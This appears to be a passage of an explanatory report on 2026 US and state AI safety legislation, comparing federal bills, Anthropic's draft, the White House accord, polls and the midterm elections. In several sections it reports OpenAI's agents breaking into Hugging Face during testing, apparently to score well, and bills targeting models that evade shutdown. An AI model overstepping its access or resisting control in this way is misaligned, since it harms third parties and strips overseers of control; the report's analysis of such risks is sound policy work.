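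The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* quotes Coxon as saying that kill switches might help in the short term but that companies needed to slow down frontier model development. The city could do little to slow it, since companies can train their models elsewhere. Menin hoped the bills would spur the federal government to act.

### The federal proposals compared

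The main proposals differ in what they would require of companies, who could stop a dangerous model, and how far they would override state laws.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model | State laws | Under way by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe | The government; companies could appeal to a federal court | Would override state AI laws | July 2026 |
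| FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, undergo independent audits, keep assessing safety | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A planned revision would override only weaker state laws | June 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Greg Casar | Release no superintelligence; pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | The ban itself, with a new federal agency to protect the public | No override reported | Early September, before the resignation |
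| Anthropic's draft | Test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, admit outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | June 2026, as a policy framework |

The details of the Senate draft come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report sourced to aides and a lobbyist. The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's survey, describes the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill.

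The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with getting Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar to work on the same bill. This is wrong, because Thune had told Reuters in July, before Coxon resigned, that the bill would address catastrophic risks. Coxon may have put pressure on them to finish. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported two days after Coxon's resignation that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

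Sanders and Casar announced their ban the week before the resignation, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*, and introduced it later in September. The resignation therefore did not prompt the bill, though it may have affected the timing and publicity.

In September, Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a second AI safety bill, in addition to John Kennedy's kill switch bill. The second bill was probably the one to create an AI Safety Board, which senators stopped on 29 September, rather than the whistleblower bill.

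### How the proposals would have treated the July attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any release. A government with power only over releases would have had no release to block. The reported terms of the Senate draft mention only releases, though the senators were still negotiating how much power the government should have.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the incident. The commerce secretary could have restricted OpenAI's internal use of the model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary might reasonably have hesitated to make that finding, because the attack killed nobody and the agents seem to have been trying to do well in a test.

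Anthropic's draft would set a similar test, which the department would have to meet in court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No known incident had caused that much harm, but the government would not have to wait for one before going to court.

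The Sanders-Casar bill would have had the broadest effect, because it would pause all advanced development until the new agency existed. But its definition of superintelligence could cause problems. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to switch it off. The bill would cover existing models if any one of these were enough, but if a model had to meet all of them, a company could argue that its model lacked one. Officials could also confirm most of these abilities only by testing a model after it was trained.

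### The criticism of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic privately sent its draft to a few congressional offices, and the press obtained a copy. Safety advocates complained that the regulation it proposed was too weak, whereas David Sacks had accused the company in 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced and answered his defence on thezvi. They disagreed most sharply about how quickly the government should be able to stop a model. Cimino compared the draft's procedure with emergency court orders against unsafe workplaces. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to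 stop the model first and argue afterwards. He accepted that officials could abuse this power but thought a quick appeal to a court would deal with that.

Mowshowitz has the stronger case if the feared catastrophe is loss of control, because a delay of days could matter. Cimino's concern also has some basis. The federal government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models in the summer, and even Mowshowitz thought it had handled this badly. An official who could halt any model without a judge could use the threat of a halt to punish a company that had displeased the president.

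Cimino and Mowshowitz also disagreed about state laws. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's draft was not strong enough. On some subjects, the draft would override stricter state rules instead of setting a minimum that states could exceed. Cimino explained that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. He said Anthropic planned to redraft the clause on state laws to make clearer that states would keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

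Mowshowitz went too far when he wrote that an incident like the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything" under the draft's thresholds. According to Cimino, the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as happened in the attack. The high thresholds apply to stopping a model. Mowshowitz did welcome the power to halt a company's internal use of a model, which he said would have been politically impossible before the attack. The attack, an accident, appears to have strengthened the proposal more than years of argument had.

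Cimino also admitted that Anthropic had no answer yet to "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient inspector. The draft included nothing from Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing development, because the company was still working out how to turn those ideas into law.

### The White House accord and the laws in force

On 29 September, Trump and the companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. KSAT said it largely allows the companies to police themselves.

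Trump signed the voluntary accord three weeks after the resignation, while continuing to dismiss fears about AI as a "hoax". The companies had their own reasons to want one. They had disclosed break-ins, their chief executives had called for slower development, and Congress was discussing rules that would bind them. A voluntary accord could address some of the criticism and burden them less than a law.

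States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has required safety plans and incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also enacted an AI law in 2026. California enacted another on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, but his resignation cannot have influenced the vote because legislators had to pass the year's bills by the end of August. Eight states were also suing OpenAI, and thezvi reports that they asked the court to stop further tests of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

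The federal bills and Sobel's bill in Britain were still proposals at the beginning of December. No American or British law banned superintelligence, required a pause, or gave a government body a specific power to stop a frontier model because it might escape human control.

### What repeated polls show

Changes in public opinion are easiest to see when pollsters repeat the same question. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov has asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race.

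| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | – | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race (YouGov) | – | 46% | – | 43% |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when people first tried ChatGPT and heard about the pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement. It then hardly moved for two years. The Gallup figure fell after 2023. Neither question mentions catastrophe, so respondents may be concerned only about jobs or fake videos. YouGov's question does mention it, but the first of these readings is from April 2023, just after the pause letter, so it cannot show whether the letter raised concern. Fear of extinction was about as common two years later, which suggests that the warnings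 in between did not steadily increase it.

These figures all predate September 2026, so they cannot show whether that month's events changed opinion for good. A lasting change would appear as higher figures on the same questions both soon after the resignation and several months later, but by December only three months had passed.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters in exit polls thought AI would do more harm than good, compared with 31 per cent of adults in Gallup's 2025 survey. Opinion may well have soured, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because voters are not a cross-section of all adults and Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which most of them did. Even if concern did rise after 2025, it could have done so without Coxon, since Americans had turned against data centres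 in February and March, months before his post.

### The November election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a major one, which gives the widely quoted total of 56 per cent.

News organisations disagreed about what those voters had been asked. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports the percentages as answers about AI and data centres, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report them as answers about data centres alone. CBS News, which has shared an exit poll with NBC in past elections, writes of "AI data centers" and also puts the share at over half.

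The difference matters because a question about two things cannot show which of them a voter had in mind. Consider three invented groups of 100 voters:

1. In the first, 56 are angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bills, and none has thought about extinction.
2. In the second, 40 are angry about bills, 10 fear losing their jobs to AI and 6 fear extinction.
3. In the third, all 56 fear extinction and have no opinion on data centres.

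The poll would report 56 per cent for each group. Fear of extinction could therefore have influenced anywhere from zero to 56 per cent of voters, and the poll does not show which figure in that range is more likely.

Other evidence suggests it was towards the lower end. In August survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans to explain in their own words their views on data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, which could include fear of catastrophe. But the survey took place before Coxon resigned, so it cannot rule out that his warning gave some voters a new reason.

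Even a separate question about extinction would not show that warnings changed how people voted, because people readily call many issues a major factor. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When voters had to choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Some voters may also have cared about AI but still supported their usual party.

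The August researchers found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48 per cent to 25, and that the link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence that data centres helped the Democrats, but it is still a correlation. Trump strongly supported data centres and had an approval rating of 38 per cent, so some people may have come to oppose them because they disliked him.

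Voters responded most directly in local ballots, where they backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 contests across ten states. None of those measures concerned how companies train or test models. To find out whether extinction warnings changed votes, pollsters would have had to question the same people before and after 8 September and ask about extinction separately.

Politicians and companies may respond to the result regardless of what caused it. Meta had already taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the campaign, which Mowshowitz read as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing strength. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance legislation that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. The legislation addresses voters' complaints about their electricity bills but would do nothing about superintelligence.

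### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some future committee chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.

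More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened.

The Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna was reportedly planning a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wanted to ban recursive self-improvement. These plans became public after Coxon warned about self-improving AI in September, but he was at most one of several influences, since Anthropic had raised the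 same danger in June and more than a thousand employees had done so in July.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants national safety standards, independent verification and protection for whistleblowers. Other Democrats may be busy with the party's promised investigation of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Democrats cannot pass these bills alone if Trump opposes them. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.
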